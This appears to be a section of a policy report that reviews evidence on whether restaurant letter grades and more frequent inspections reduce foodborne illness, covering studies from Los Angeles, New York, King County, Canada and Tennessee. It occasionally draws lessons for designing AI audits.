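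The geographic pattern also casts doubt on the cards' effect, because the fall should have been largest in Los Angeles and smaller further away if they were responsible. Reported salmonella fell about twice as much in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998. Ho and colleagues also compared zip codes just inside and just outside the Los Angeles county line, and found that admissions dropped at least as much outside it.

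They looked for one kind of spillover, from the television report that had led to the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 5 percent more in the parts of Southern California that could receive the station than in the parts that could not, but the margin of error was so wide that this test could have missed a large effect. Their search of newspaper archives is a little more helpful, because it found only one article about the broadcast in the region's papers outside Los Angeles County.

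Handan-Nader and Ho also repeated Jin and Leslie's new analysis with data from 1993 and 1994 added. Relative to the rest of California, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles were 21 percent above their 1993 level in 1994, still 19 percent above it in 1997, and 5 percent below it in 1998 and 1999. A study that begins in 1995 includes the fall but not the earlier rise. Relative to the rest of Southern California, admissions in Los Angeles stayed within about 8 percent of their 1993 level.

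The gap between Los Angeles and the rest of the state closed suddenly in 1998, though a recovery from an outbreak might be expected to close it gradually. But the gap also closed at that time in the rest of Southern California, so the cause was regional. A change in the region's food supply is a likelier explanation than grade cards in one county's restaurant windows.

San Bernardino County adopted letter grades modelled on the Los Angeles system in 2004, and Kern County did the same in 2006. Ho and colleagues found no sign that reported illness fell in either county compared with similar counties elsewhere in the state. These small samples could hide a modest benefit, but a 20 percent fall should have been at least faintly visible.

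Even if Los Angeles had done better than its neighbours, changes other than the cards could have been the reason. Jin and Leslie wrote that the county had introduced the cards with "no change in inspections or closure criteria", but Ho and colleagues found evidence to the contrary in the county ordinance and in newspaper reports from the time. The ordinance that created the cards also required restaurant managers to become certified in food handling. The health department hired dozens of extra inspectors, began to close restaurants that had critical violations on successive visits, and for a time closed restaurants at three times the usual rate. The head of the department called it a "Marshall Plan for restaurant inspections". Some of these measures might well prevent illness, but any fall in illness they caused would be evidence for stricter inspection, not for telling the public the results.

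### Salmonella in New York

New York offers better data than Los Angeles did. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, used laboratory-confirmed salmonella infections. The city had roughly 900 to 1,300 of these a year in the decade they focused on. They compared the city with the rest of New York State from 1994 to 2015 and fitted separate trends before and after grading began in 2010. They chose salmonella because kitchens can spread it in many ways, including through raw ingredients, dirty surfaces, infected workers and food held at the wrong temperature.

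| Average salmonella infections per 100,000 people | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 15.8 | 12.6 | −3.2 |
| Rest of New York State | 12.9 | 12.0 | −0.9 |

The city's rate fell by 2.3 more than the rest of the state's, or about 190 fewer reported infections a year. Firestone and Hedberg's main result is that after grading began, the city's rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state, compared with the years just before, with a margin of error from about 2 to 8 percent. The rate did not drop immediately in 2010, and they had not expected it to, since inspectors need time to reach every restaurant and owners need time to improve.

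A decline of 5.3 percent a year compounds to about 24 percent over five years. That would be a large effect for grades to have, because many people catch salmonella at home. If restaurants caused half of all infections, grades would have had to prevent nearly half of restaurant infections.

The improvement in hygiene also only loosely matches the fall in illness. The largest yearly fall in infections, almost 15 percent, came in 2011, although results on first inspections had not improved in the first year of grading. Even later, there was hardly any change in violations for food temperature, which directly affects how fast salmonella grows. Better hand-washing could still have prevented some infections, and the yearly figures are erratic, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt that grading reduced illness but does not rule it out.

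Changes in how the city detected and reported cases could also have affected the trend. New York made laboratories report infections electronically from 2006, and in 2009 it joined a national programme to improve the detection of salmonella. Firestone and Hedberg argue that better detection would have raised the city's figures, making grading look less effective than it was. But much of that rise may have come before 2010, when grading began. It could then have hidden a decline that was already under way, so that the decline seemed to start with grading.

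The larger problem, which Firestone and Hedberg acknowledge, is that the grades came with other changes to inspections, fines and training, and their data cannot separate the effects. They describe their result as an association rather than a causal effect. They also did not know whether the people who fell ill had eaten in a restaurant. Their recommendation that other places consider letter grades goes further than their evidence supports.

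### When the neighbours improve too

The most important result comes from a secondary analysis of 2000 to 2015 that separates the counties around New York City from the rest of the state. Compared with the years just before grading, salmonella fell by 8.8 percent a year in the city and by 7.5 percent a year in the surrounding counties, where restaurants had no city grades. If those counties are the right comparison, the extra fall in the city was about 1.3 percentage points a year. The main estimate of 5.3 percent comes from comparing the city with the entire rest of the state, much of which is far away.

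Firestone and Hedberg attribute the suburban decline to commuting. Health departments record an infection where the patient lives, so when a commuter avoids food poisoning in Manhattan, their suburb records one fewer infection. About 550,000 people commute to Manhattan from outside the city, and many others visit.

This must account for some of the decline if the grades worked at all, but it is less likely to explain nearly all of it. If city restaurants were the only cause, suburban residents must have benefited about 85 percent as much as city residents. Yet many suburban residents do not commute, and those who do eat many of their meals near home. Counties with more commuters should also have improved more. Firestone and Hedberg had the county figures to check this but report no such comparison.

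In both Los Angeles and New York, illness fell almost as much just outside the area with grades as inside it, and much less further away. Either something regional reduced illness on both sides of the city or county line, or the grades helped people on both sides. Los Angeles has a documented regional cause, which fits the timing better. Nobody has identified an equivalent for New York, so spillover from the grades remains a more serious possibility there.

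Neither city's data can settle whether grades reduced illness, because the answer depends largely on the choice of control group. Nearby places share the city's suppliers and outbreaks, so they are the best guide to what would have happened without grades, but they are also the places that grades are most likely to affect. Grades are unlikely to affect distant places, but those places have different outbreaks. Because the neighbouring areas improved, the whole difference between the city and distant areas can't be attributed to grades.

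A suitable comparison would be even harder to find for AI. A developer usually releases the same model in many countries, so an audit that one government requires could change what users get everywhere. If incidents then became rarer worldwide, nobody could easily tell whether the audit was the cause.

### Surveys of health departments

Another approach is to compare many health departments at once. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent ... Outbreaks*, surveyed local agencies about how they grade restaurants and handle complaints. For the 70 agencies in their analysis, they matched the answers to the restaurant outbreaks reported from each area to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention between 2016 and 2018.

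Kim and colleagues found that agencies with letter grades reported 93 percent fewer outbreaks than agencies without them, after adjusting for the number of restaurants and inspections and how agencies collect complaints. Agencies with numerical scores reported about three times as many outbreaks as agencies without scores. They suggest that the public finds numbers harder to interpret than letters. That might explain why scores would fail to prevent outbreaks, but not why agencies that use them would report three times as many.

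The confidence interval printed for the 93 percent figure is also wrong. The estimated ratio of outbreaks is 0.074, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.186 to 0.295, which excludes the estimate. The standard error in the same table implies a lower limit of about 0.0186, so the printed limit is probably missing a zero after the decimal point. The corrected interval, 71 to 98 percent fewer outbreaks, contains the estimate, but reductions of that size are still far larger than any researchers have claimed for Los Angeles or New York.

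Only 17.7 percent of the agencies approached answered the first survey, and 55 percent of those answered the second, so the final sample is under 10 percent of the original list. That list contained only agencies that had joined a voluntary federal programme for improving food regulation. Agencies that join such a programme and answer two surveys are unlikely to be typical.

A more basic difficulty is that the study counts reported outbreaks, and a department can report only the outbreaks it finds. Kim and colleagues tried to adjust for this. They found that agencies with a central database of complaints reported twice as many outbreaks as those without one, presumably because they were better at noticing clusters of illness. But staffing, training and willingness to investigate also affect how many outbreaks a department finds, and the survey did not measure them. If departments with letter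 grades search less thoroughly for outbreaks, their restaurants will appear safer.

Their statistical model also assumes that every area has at least one outbreak, so it cannot include an agency that reported none. Every area may in fact have an outbreak, but not every agency reports one, so the assumption reduces the information available from an already small sample. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the study had too little statistical power.

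In the survey, agencies that required restaurants to display their results on the premises reported 20 percent more outbreaks than those that did not, and agencies that published results online reported 24 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. If letter grades prevent outbreaks by informing diners, displaying results at the door should reduce outbreaks substantially, but the survey found no sign that it did. However, display requirements and letter grades are often used together, and with 70 agencies the model may not have been able to separate their effects.

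## Randomised evidence on grading and on inspection frequency

In 2017 King County introduced restaurant ratings in four regions at different dates, in random order, so researchers did not have to choose a fair comparison area afterwards. Handan-Nader and colleagues, who ran this first randomised trial of restaurant grading, found no fall in foodborne illness and no change in how kitchens handled food. The trial is good evidence against a large, immediate benefit like the one once reported for Los Angeles, but much weaker evidence against a small or slow one. In separate trials, Canadian health departments inspected some restaurants more often than others and found no improvement in hygiene.

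### Why the county randomised areas

The county could seldom tie an illness to a restaurant, so it was impractical to run the simplest experiment, which would have graded a random half of the county's restaurants and counted the people each half made ill. Of 3,280 complaints, laboratory tests had confirmed 21, and epidemiologists had judged a link probable in only another 69. Tracing an illness can mean reconstructing two weeks of someone's meals, comparing cases with people who stayed well, and inspecting the suspected kitchen. Health officials do know patients' zip codes, so the researchers could compare areas instead of restaurants.

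Grades are meant to make restaurants compete on hygiene, so comparing single restaurants could also have understated the benefit of grading. If a café posts a good rating, the ungraded café next door may clean up to keep its customers, which would narrow the difference between the two.

The county had to introduce ratings everywhere by the end of 2017, so no area could go without them for long. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019), written by two of the trial's leaders, reports that about 2,000 residents had petitioned for a better rating system. Large outbreaks in 2015, including one at the Chipotle chain, added to the pressure. The rate of hospitalisation for foodborne illness had risen by 60 percent between 2013 and 2015, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

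The county had a practical reason to stagger the launch, because a small group of inspectors could learn the system and then train the rest. It agreed to start ratings in one region each quarter and to let the researchers randomise the order. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, one region starts with ratings while the other three serve as controls, and the controls then join one at a time until all four regions have ratings.

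### Drawing regions that could be compared

The researchers measured illness mainly by seven infections, including salmonella and campylobacter, that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. These reports were about 8.5 times as numerous as hospitalisations and fluctuated less. For each region and quarter, the statistical model divides the illness rate into four parts:

illness rate = region's usual level + county-wide level that quarter + effect of grading, if it has begun + chance variation

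The first term accounts for lasting differences between regions, and the second accounts for outbreaks that hit the whole county. Neither accounts for an outbreak confined to one region in one quarter, which can therefore be miscounted as an effect of grading. The county's existing administrative regions had many such rises and falls that other regions did not share.

Handan-Nader and colleagues therefore drew new regions. Their program started from four randomly chosen zip codes and added neighbouring ones until each region had at least 50,000 people. It then kept adding neighbours as long as this made the regions' illness rates in 2011 to 2016 more alike. It could leave a zip code out of the evaluation, although restaurants there would still get ratings. After 2.3 million runs the researchers had 17.5 million possible maps. They discarded maps that gave one inspection office too much of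 the work, included under half the county's zip codes, or made the regions too unequal in income. From the rest they kept the five in which the regions' illness rates had moved most closely together.

Each map allowed 24 rollout orders, making 120 possible rollouts in all. The researchers drew one on 13 December 2016, before grading began, so nobody could adjust the regions later to get a better result.

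The researchers also used the 120 possible rollouts to test for statistical significance. They calculated the effect of grading under the actual rollout, then repeated the calculation as if each of the others had happened instead. If grading had no effect, the result for the actual rollout should be typical of the 120. On illness data from before the trial, this method found a false effect about 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a conventional test. When the researchers added an artificial 20 percent fall to those data, the method detected it 85 percent of the time, which is the source of the trial's power figure.

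### Reported illness did not fall

The table shows the estimated effects of grading. The rates are per 10,000 residents per quarter.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported foodborne illnesses | +0.15 | −0.07 to +0.44 |
| Hospitalisations for foodborne illness | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.11 |
| Complaints of foodborne illness | +0.13 | −0.03 to +0.30 |
| Probable or confirmed outbreaks | +0.09 | +0.01 to +0.14 |
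| Risky practices seen by independent observers, in regions with grading | +3% | −12% to +16% |
| Risky practices seen by independent observers, in restaurants already graded | −5% | −19% to +7% |

Reported illness was 14 percent higher than usual where grading had begun. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is no reason to think that grades make people ill. Campylobacter infections rose across the county in the third quarter of 2017, and total illness rose somewhat more in the region that had received ratings first. But if ratings had made kitchens much safer, illness should have risen least in that region.

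At the favourable end of the interval, grading would have prevented 0.07 illnesses per 10,000 residents per quarter, a fall of about 7 percent. A fall that size would still matter to a health department. Washington State wanted to cut the main foodborne illnesses by 34 percent by 2020, and 7 percent would have been a fifth of that. Handan-Nader and colleagues estimate that preventing 7 percent of salmonella and campylobacter infections would be worth about $220,000 a year. For two years, preparing the ratings took 5 to 20 percent of the effort of an $11 million food programme, though running them costs less.

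The 7 percent limit is partly due to chance. If the estimate had been zero with the same margin of error, the interval would have included falls of up to about 20 percent. The result is still strong evidence against the old Los Angeles figure, but 7 percent isn't a firm upper limit on the effect of grades.

Handan-Nader and colleagues give the largest plausible fall in hospitalisations as 11 percent, but this seems to be a mistake. They appear to have divided a quarterly change by an annual rate. They counted about one hospitalisation for every five reported illnesses, or roughly 0.2 per 10,000 residents per quarter, so a fall of 0.09 would be more than 40 percent. The larger figure also fits their decision, made while planning the trial, not to rely on hospital data. The case against a large benefit therefore rests on the reported illnesses.

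### Observers with no power to grade

To measure hygiene separately from any citation effect, the county hired contractors from outside its inspection staff, and the US Food and Drug Administration helped to train them. The contractors visited randomly chosen restaurants for about 20 minutes with a short checklist of risky practices, such as poor hand-washing and letting raw food contaminate cooked food. They gave owners no report and could not affect any rating. The county budgeted about $86,000 for 900 hours of this work. Otherwise, the trial cost the county little more than some extra staff time and $1,450 for hospital data.

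Over 18 months the contractors saw no clear change in practices. Even at the most favourable end of the intervals, violations would fall by 12 to 19 percent, or only a little over one per visit.

The county's official inspectors recorded fewer of the serious "red" violations, which count towards a rating, but about as many of the less serious "blue" ones as before, which do not count. If kitchens had become cleaner overall, both kinds should have fallen, as should the violations that the contractors saw. The likelier explanation is a citation effect, in which inspectors became more lenient.

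The evidence that grading made inspectors less strict is weaker than Ho and Elias suggest. Red violations dropped in all four regions at once at the beginning of 2017, when only one region had ratings, so the random order of the rollout can't show that grading caused the drop. When Handan-Nader and colleagues adjusted for each quarter instead of each year, the fall in red violations relative to blue ones was no longer statistically significant. Inspectors had also just moved to new areas. The researchers suggest that inspectors may have become more lenient everywhere because they knew ratings were coming. Owners may also have fixed their most serious problems in anticipation, but the contractors could not check this because they did not start work until 2017.

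Official inspection results were a poor guide to the policy's success. The county's health department, Public Health – Seattle & King County (2018), announced that the new system had "achieved measurable success", citing, among other evidence, a rise in the share of restaurants with perfect scores from 52 to 55 percent. Inspectors would have produced the same rise by overlooking a few serious violations.

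The contractors are probably the most useful part of the trial for anyone designing AI audits. With so few frontier developers, a government could hardly randomise audits among them and compare how many serious incidents followed. It could more easily pay a second team to examine some of the same models and report confidentially, without affecting any rating. If the official auditors' findings improved while the second team's did not, the official auditors would probably have become more lenient.

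### More confirmed outbreaks

The only statistically significant result in the table is a rise in outbreaks that the county judged probable or confirmed after someone complained. This could be good news, because a health department that hears from more sick diners can link cases it would otherwise treat as unrelated. The new window signs carried a scannable code linking to instructions for reporting food poisoning.

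Handan-Nader and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but can't establish it. The rise in complaints was not statistically significant, and the increase in outbreaks came mostly from the region that received ratings first. News coverage of the launch may have prompted people there to report illness for a while.

Shellfish contaminated with norovirus also caused outbreaks in early 2017, disproportionately in that region. These outbreaks may fully explain the finding, since the county had found only 53 probable or confirmed outbreaks through complaints in the previous six years, and a few more in one place could produce a significant result. The researchers reply that earlier norovirus outbreaks had seldom led so many people to complain independently.

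The county had also hired a full-time foodborne illness investigator in late 2016 and had begun posting its investigations online a year earlier. Both changes should have affected all four regions equally, but they may have made the extra public attention in the first region more productive. People reported illness about a day sooner after grading began, which makes an investigation easier, although that difference could be due to chance.

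One "significant" result among the six outcomes in the table is also not very surprising. If grading had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5 percent threshold would still be about one in four.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial's main weakness is that it was short. The first region received ratings only nine months before the last, and after that no ungraded region remained for comparison. The statistical model treated the effect of grading as immediate and constant, which seemed reasonable because the effect in Los Angeles had apparently appeared within a single quarter. In New York, however, results on first inspections took more than a year to improve. If restaurant owners in King County responded as slowly, the trial would have ended before much improvement appeared.

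Many restaurants also had no sign for part of the time that the trial counted them as graded. Kent Reporter's *New food safety rating system coming to Kent in July* reported that a restaurant might not get its sign as soon as its area's phase began. In February 2018, after all four phases had started, the health department said that over 75 percent of restaurants had one. The estimates therefore measure the effect of launching a grading policy, and having a sign in every window might have somewhat more effect.

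The rating may have weakened the incentive to clean up quickly, because it averaged four inspections and one good result might not change the sign. Averaging also meant that inspections before October 2017 would count towards the first ratings in the last region, so owners there had a reason to improve early. That would have narrowed the difference between graded and ungraded regions.

Diners who ate outside their own region could also blur the comparison, so the researchers made each region a continuous block. They also compared hospitalisations in the whole county with a weighted mix of other Washington counties that had followed the same trend from 2000 to 2016. King County did no better than this mix in 2017, which makes it less likely that grading helped all four regions at once. But hospital figures are erratic, the test covers a single year, and most of the weight in the mix fell on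 two neighbouring counties, which may have shared in any benefit.

King County reported that about 55 percent of restaurants were "Excellent", 36 percent "Good" and 8 percent "Okay" at the launch, so the signs did at least distinguish between restaurants. But the county's system is also unusual, so the result may not apply elsewhere. A letter grade based on one visit and tied to fines, as in New York, might have a different effect. Handan-Nader and colleagues respond that grading systems vary so much that results from any one place are hard to apply elsewhere, and they propose running similar trials in more places.

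King County no longer uses the system that the researchers tested. In its newsletter to food businesses, *Behind the Kitchen Curtain* (2023), Public Health – Seattle & King County announced that it would stop setting different cut-offs by zip code because customers and owners found them confusing. The county kept the ratings. Ho and Elias had predicted this in 2019 because the public liked the ratings and the county's leaders supported them.

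### Whether more frequent inspections help

A health department that doubts the value of signs could spend the money on more visits. Hamilton, Ontario, had some reason to expect more visits to help, because the share of its routine inspections that needed no follow-up rose from 43 to 77 percent between 2001 and 2003, as inspectors completed more of the visits that the province requires. The share then levelled off, although inspectors went on completing more visits.

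In *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance*, Newbold, McKeary and colleagues (2008) tested whether inspecting kitchens more often than the provincial standard of three times a year would help. They randomly assigned Hamilton's high-risk kitchens, mainly full-service restaurants, to three, four or five routine inspections in 2006. Nothing else about the rules or training changed.

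| Planned inspections in 2006 | Kitchens analysed | Follow-up visits per routine inspection | Critical violations per routine inspection | Other violations per routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 242 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| Four | 76 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| Five | 56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 1.14 |

More visits brought no consistent improvement, and critical violations were slightly more common with five visits than with three, although the difference was not statistically significant. Among inspectors who answered a survey, the share who expected extra routine visits to reduce the need for follow-ups fell over the year from 76 percent to 37 percent.

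The trial is weaker than its random assignment suggests. Newbold and colleagues assigned 110 kitchens to four visits and 110 to five, but many closed, changed hands or did not get all their visits. The researchers then moved kitchens that had received too few visits into a group with a lower number of visits. The kitchens that received all five visits may therefore differ systematically from the others. Keeping every kitchen in its original group would have avoided this. The groups also became so small that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

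Most owners didn't notice that inspectors were coming more often. Owners who don't notice the extra visits have no reason to fear them, so the visits would help only by letting inspectors find and correct problems on the day. One inspector reported that owners with repeated critical violations were "not overly concerned" about doing better, and the inspector wanted tougher enforcement and public disclosure instead.

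In a later Canadian trial, reported in *Restaurant inspection frequency*, Medu, Turner and colleagues (2016) studied 151 restaurants around Saskatoon that had each received at least three elevated-risk ratings in three years. They randomly assigned 73 to two routine inspections a year and the other 78 to the usual one. Critical hazards fell by 61 percent over the trial, but they fell in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly at the end.

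Without the control group, the health department could easily have attributed that 61 percent to the extra visits. Restaurants chosen for a run of bad results tend to look better later, since some of those results were bad luck. In Hamilton, critical violations per inspection similarly fell in 2006 to half the previous year's rate across all the kitchens in the analysis.

Older research is mixed. Newbold and colleagues cite a randomised study in Ottawa-Carleton, published in 1984, in which more frequent inspections did not improve sanitation. They also cite a smaller study from 1999 in which up to four visits a year did improve it. For *The effects of inspection frequency and food handler education* (1995), Mathias, Sizto and colleagues sent senior inspectors to 30 randomly chosen Canadian restaurants. Violations were worse where more than a year had passed since the last inspection, but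 a shorter gap made no difference. The study did not assign restaurants to different inspection frequencies, and those left uninspected for over a year may have been unusual in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that occasional inspections matter and extra ones add little.

None of these Canadian trials compared inspection with no inspection. The nearest evidence comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. Injuries are a better measure than violations,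 because an inspector's leniency can't reduce them. A government about to introduce AI audits is choosing between some inspection and none, so the Californian result is closer to its situation than the trials of a fourth or fifth kitchen visit.

Where inspections already exist, choosing whom to inspect may matter more than inspecting more often. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. Compliance with pollution rules rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even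 though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

Hamilton's inspectors also wanted to spend more time on the worst kitchens. The Saskatoon health department sent its extra inspections to restaurants with bad records, but those restaurants did not do measurably better as a result. One more routine visit a year may be too little to change a badly run kitchen, particularly if the owner expects no serious penalty.

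## How much inspectors disagree, and whether scores predict illness

The Canadian trials judged extra visits by the violations inspectors recorded, and letter grades summarize the same records, so both are only as reliable as those records. In King County, two inspectors visiting the same kitchen together disagreed more than half the time. Studies conflict on whether restaurants that cause outbreaks had scored worse beforehand.

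Inspection scores are reliable if another inspector, or the same one on another day, would give a kitchen about the same score, and valid if kitchens with worse scores are more likely to make people ill. Scores can be reliable without being valid, because inspectors could agree perfectly about things that have little to do with food poisoning. But a score that depends mostly on which inspector came and when can't track the risk of illness closely.

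### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

The best measurement of disagreement comes from a trial in King County before the county introduced ratings. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes how researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to "peer review" for 16 weeks. One day a week, each went out with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored the kitchen separately and then discussed their differences. The other inspectors worked as before.

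The paired inspectors disagreed on nearly 60 percent of their joint visits. Ho and Elias explain that on those visits the two inspectors cited major items differently, even when they agreed about the risks.

The figure is less alarming given the length of the form, which had 52 items. If about half of those were major, and two inspectors differed on each one just 3.5 percent of the time, they would still differ on at least one major item in about 60 percent of kitchens. But most items are in order in most kitchens, and inspectors can easily agree on those. A single major violation can also change a grade.

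Some of the disagreement was about the rules. In a 2016 essay republished by Stanford Law School, Ho and Elias mention two Seattle inspectors who saw the same restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. The federal model code is nearly 800 pages long, which gives inspectors many rules to disagree about.

Other differences arose because some inspectors looked harder than others. Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience, routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A slicer that looks spotless can be filthy inside, and one like that had contributed to a salmonella outbreak at several venues the year before. Some inspectors also noticed a problem but only talked to the manager about it. A fast-food chain owner whose branches all had the same safety rules concluded that this partly explained why their scores varied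 so much.

In more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups made alone, peer review raised the number of violations detected by 17 to 19 percent. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the gap between lenient and strict inspectors narrowed.

The trial randomised inspectors rather than individual inspections, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 28,000 inspections suggests, and Ho says only that peer review "appeared to" reduce variability. The extra citations are not necessarily all correct, but inspectors who cite more after comparing notes with colleagues are probably catching some real problems that they used to pass over. The county made peer review routine for all its inspectors, although Ho and Elias report that large differences between inspectors remained.

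Inspectors of more technical businesses also differ in how much they catch. According to the Stanford Law School essay, individual nuclear safety inspectors can detect anywhere from under 10 percent to over 60 percent of violations.

### A checklist made no difference

Giving inspectors a checklist would cost less than sending them out in pairs, and King County unintentionally tested a checklist when it revised its health code in 2005. The checklist covered only critical violations, which made up about half of the total. Inspectors still had to recall the rest unaided, as they had previously done for all violations.

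In a research brief for the Cato Institute (2018), Ho, Sherman and Wyman examine 15 violations that were identical before and after the revision. They used difference-in-differences on 95,087 inspections from 2001 to 2009 by 37 inspectors who had served under both versions, comparing how the same inspector treated the same restaurant. If inspectors had been forgetting to check things, citations for items on the checklist should have risen relative to citations for the rest.

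The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. But giving a violation more prominence did change how inspectors cited it, even where the rule stayed the same. Forgetfulness was apparently not the main reason for missed violations, and inspectors can't tell from a long list which items matter most. Having AI auditors compare judgements on the same case would probably do more to make them consistent than lengthening their list of questions.

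### The inspector's day

An inspector's strictness also varies from hour to hour. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections by local health departments. They estimated how the number of violations cited depended on the inspection's place in the inspector's day and on what the inspector had found at the previous business.

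Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.07 percent fewer when a visit risked keeping them past their usual finishing time. At those rates, a kitchen inspected fourth in the day would get about 9 percent fewer citations than if it had been inspected first, and about 14 percent fewer if the visit also risked running past that time. They checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner places until the afternoon and found that this did not explain the decline, which they attribute to tiredness and the wish to go home.

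Each additional violation that an inspector found at one business also raised the number cited at the next by 1.51 percent, so an inspector coming from a kitchen with five more violations than usual would cite about 8 percent more. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a business that had got worse since its last inspection, but they did not become more lenient after visiting one that had improved. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen affects inspectors' mood and lowers their expectations of the next kitchen.

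The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if departments removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effects of the previous stop. It is hard to see how departments could double the effects of the previous stop, since they cannot send inspectors to a dirty kitchen before every visit. The estimate also treats extra citations as real violations that inspectors would otherwise have missed. That is plausible for violations missed because an inspector was tired, but less clearly right for extra citations from an inspector still annoyed by the last restaurant.

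These biases are small compared with the lasting differences between inspectors described below. They are also easy to reduce, because a department can limit how many visits an inspector makes in a day or send inspectors to the riskiest kitchens in the morning.

### From one inspection to the next

Diners use a grade to judge what a kitchen is like today, perhaps months after the inspection. That works only if a restaurant's scores are fairly stable. Ho tested their stability in New York by comparing unannounced first inspections from successive cycles at 14,552 restaurants during the first year and a half of grading. He did the same for routine inspections in San Diego.

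A restaurant's score explained about a quarter of the variation in its next score in San Diego, but less than 2 percent in New York. New York restaurants that scored in the A range had a 37 percent chance of scoring in the A range at their next initial inspection, compared with 27 percent for those in the B range and 20 percent for those in the C range. Choosing an A over a C therefore gave diners some assurance, but much less than the cards suggested.

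A restaurant's scores could vary widely between inspections. Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, scored 23 on its first inspection under the new system. It earned an A with an 8 on the reinspection, then scored 41 at the start of the next cycle. Mamoun's, a falafel shop, scored 59, then 5, 16, 9, 27 and 26.

This could happen even if inspectors made no mistakes, because an owner who scored 59 has good reason to clean up and one who scored 5 may relax. Ho therefore repeated the comparison using only restaurants that scored in the A range both times, and the earlier score still explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the later one. Narrowing the range of scores weakens any correlation, but under the same restriction in San Diego, the earlier score still explained 27 percent.

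Ho's preferred explanation is New York's complicated score sheet. Inspectors there could choose among 68 scored violations, compared with 48 in San Diego, and had a wider range of points for most of them. San Diego had one item for rodents, insects and other animals, worth 2 or 4 points. New York had separate items for rats, mice, roaches and flies, each worth 5 to 8 points, or 28 at worst. Thirty fresh mouse droppings in one area counted for 6 points, and thirty-one for 7. The city had introduced points partly to make inspections more objective, but with rules this detailed, inspectors have more decisions on which they can differ.

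A comparison of two cities can't prove that the score sheet was responsible. San Diego had been grading restaurants since 1947, while New York had used points only since 2003. A 2009 audit found that only 67 of New York's roughly 160 inspectors made more than a hundred restaurant inspections a year. Los Angeles offers some support for Ho's view, because it scored restaurants much as San Diego did and had similarly consistent results, although its inspectors specialised even less.

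Consistent scores can also be misleading, because inspectors who can see the last score may give a similar one without meaning to. Ho acknowledges this possibility for San Diego, but points out that New York's inspectors also seem to have had access to earlier results. A restaurant's scores would also look stable if the same strict inspector kept returning to it.

### Scores and outbreaks

*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) covers the largest set of inspections in this research, 167,574 routine inspections of 29,008 Tennessee restaurants between January 1993 and April 2000. It also examines the records of 49 restaurants that health departments had identified as sources of outbreaks between 1999 and 2002.

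Those 49 restaurants averaged 81.2 out of 100 on their last routine inspection before the outbreak and 81.6 on the one before that. The average for all inspections was 82.2, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The comparison probably understates the gap. Average scores in Tennessee rose from 80.2 in 1993 to 83.8 in 2000, so restaurants that had outbreaks around 2000 should be compared with an average close to 83.8. They would then be about two and a half points below average instead of one. That difference is still small, and which inspector visited could matter far more. Among the 190 inspectors who had made at least 100 inspections, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. County averages ranged only from 75 to 88, so differences between places are unlikely to explain the whole spread among inspectors.

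The items that make up the score are another reason for the weak result. Tennessee inspectors checked 44 items, of which 13 were critical to food safety. None of the 12 violations they cited most often was critical, and the top three concerned floors, walls and ceilings, and equipment that did not touch food. More than 9,000 inspections scored above 90 despite a critical violation, while 1,698 inspections with scores of 60 to 80 had no critical violations. Jones and colleagues did find that restaurants with later outbreaks were more likely to have been cited for poor hand-washing and hygiene or for badly stored toxic products. They gave this finding little weight because it rests on so few outbreaks.

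Researchers in Miami also found almost no link between inspection results and outbreaks. *An assessment of the ability of routine restaurant inspections to predict food-borne outbreaks* (Cruz, Katz and Suarez, 2001) compared 51 restaurants that had outbreaks in 1995 with 76 randomly selected ones that did not. The two groups had similar overall results and numbers of critical violations. Only vermin citations differed, with odds 3.3 times as high in the outbreak group, but the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 13.1, and one such result among many violations could easily be due to chance.

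The main counterexample comes from Seattle. Irwin, Ballard and colleagues (1989), in *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness*, matched each of 28 restaurants that had outbreaks in 1986 and early 1987 with two others inspected in the same health district at about the same time. According to Ho, the risk was higher at restaurants with an "unsatisfactory" inspection result. This suggests that very bad scores may be informative even if the difference between a good score and a middling one is not. Reske, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, also cite a Los Angeles study from 2002 in which restaurants with lower scores had more incidents of foodborne illness.

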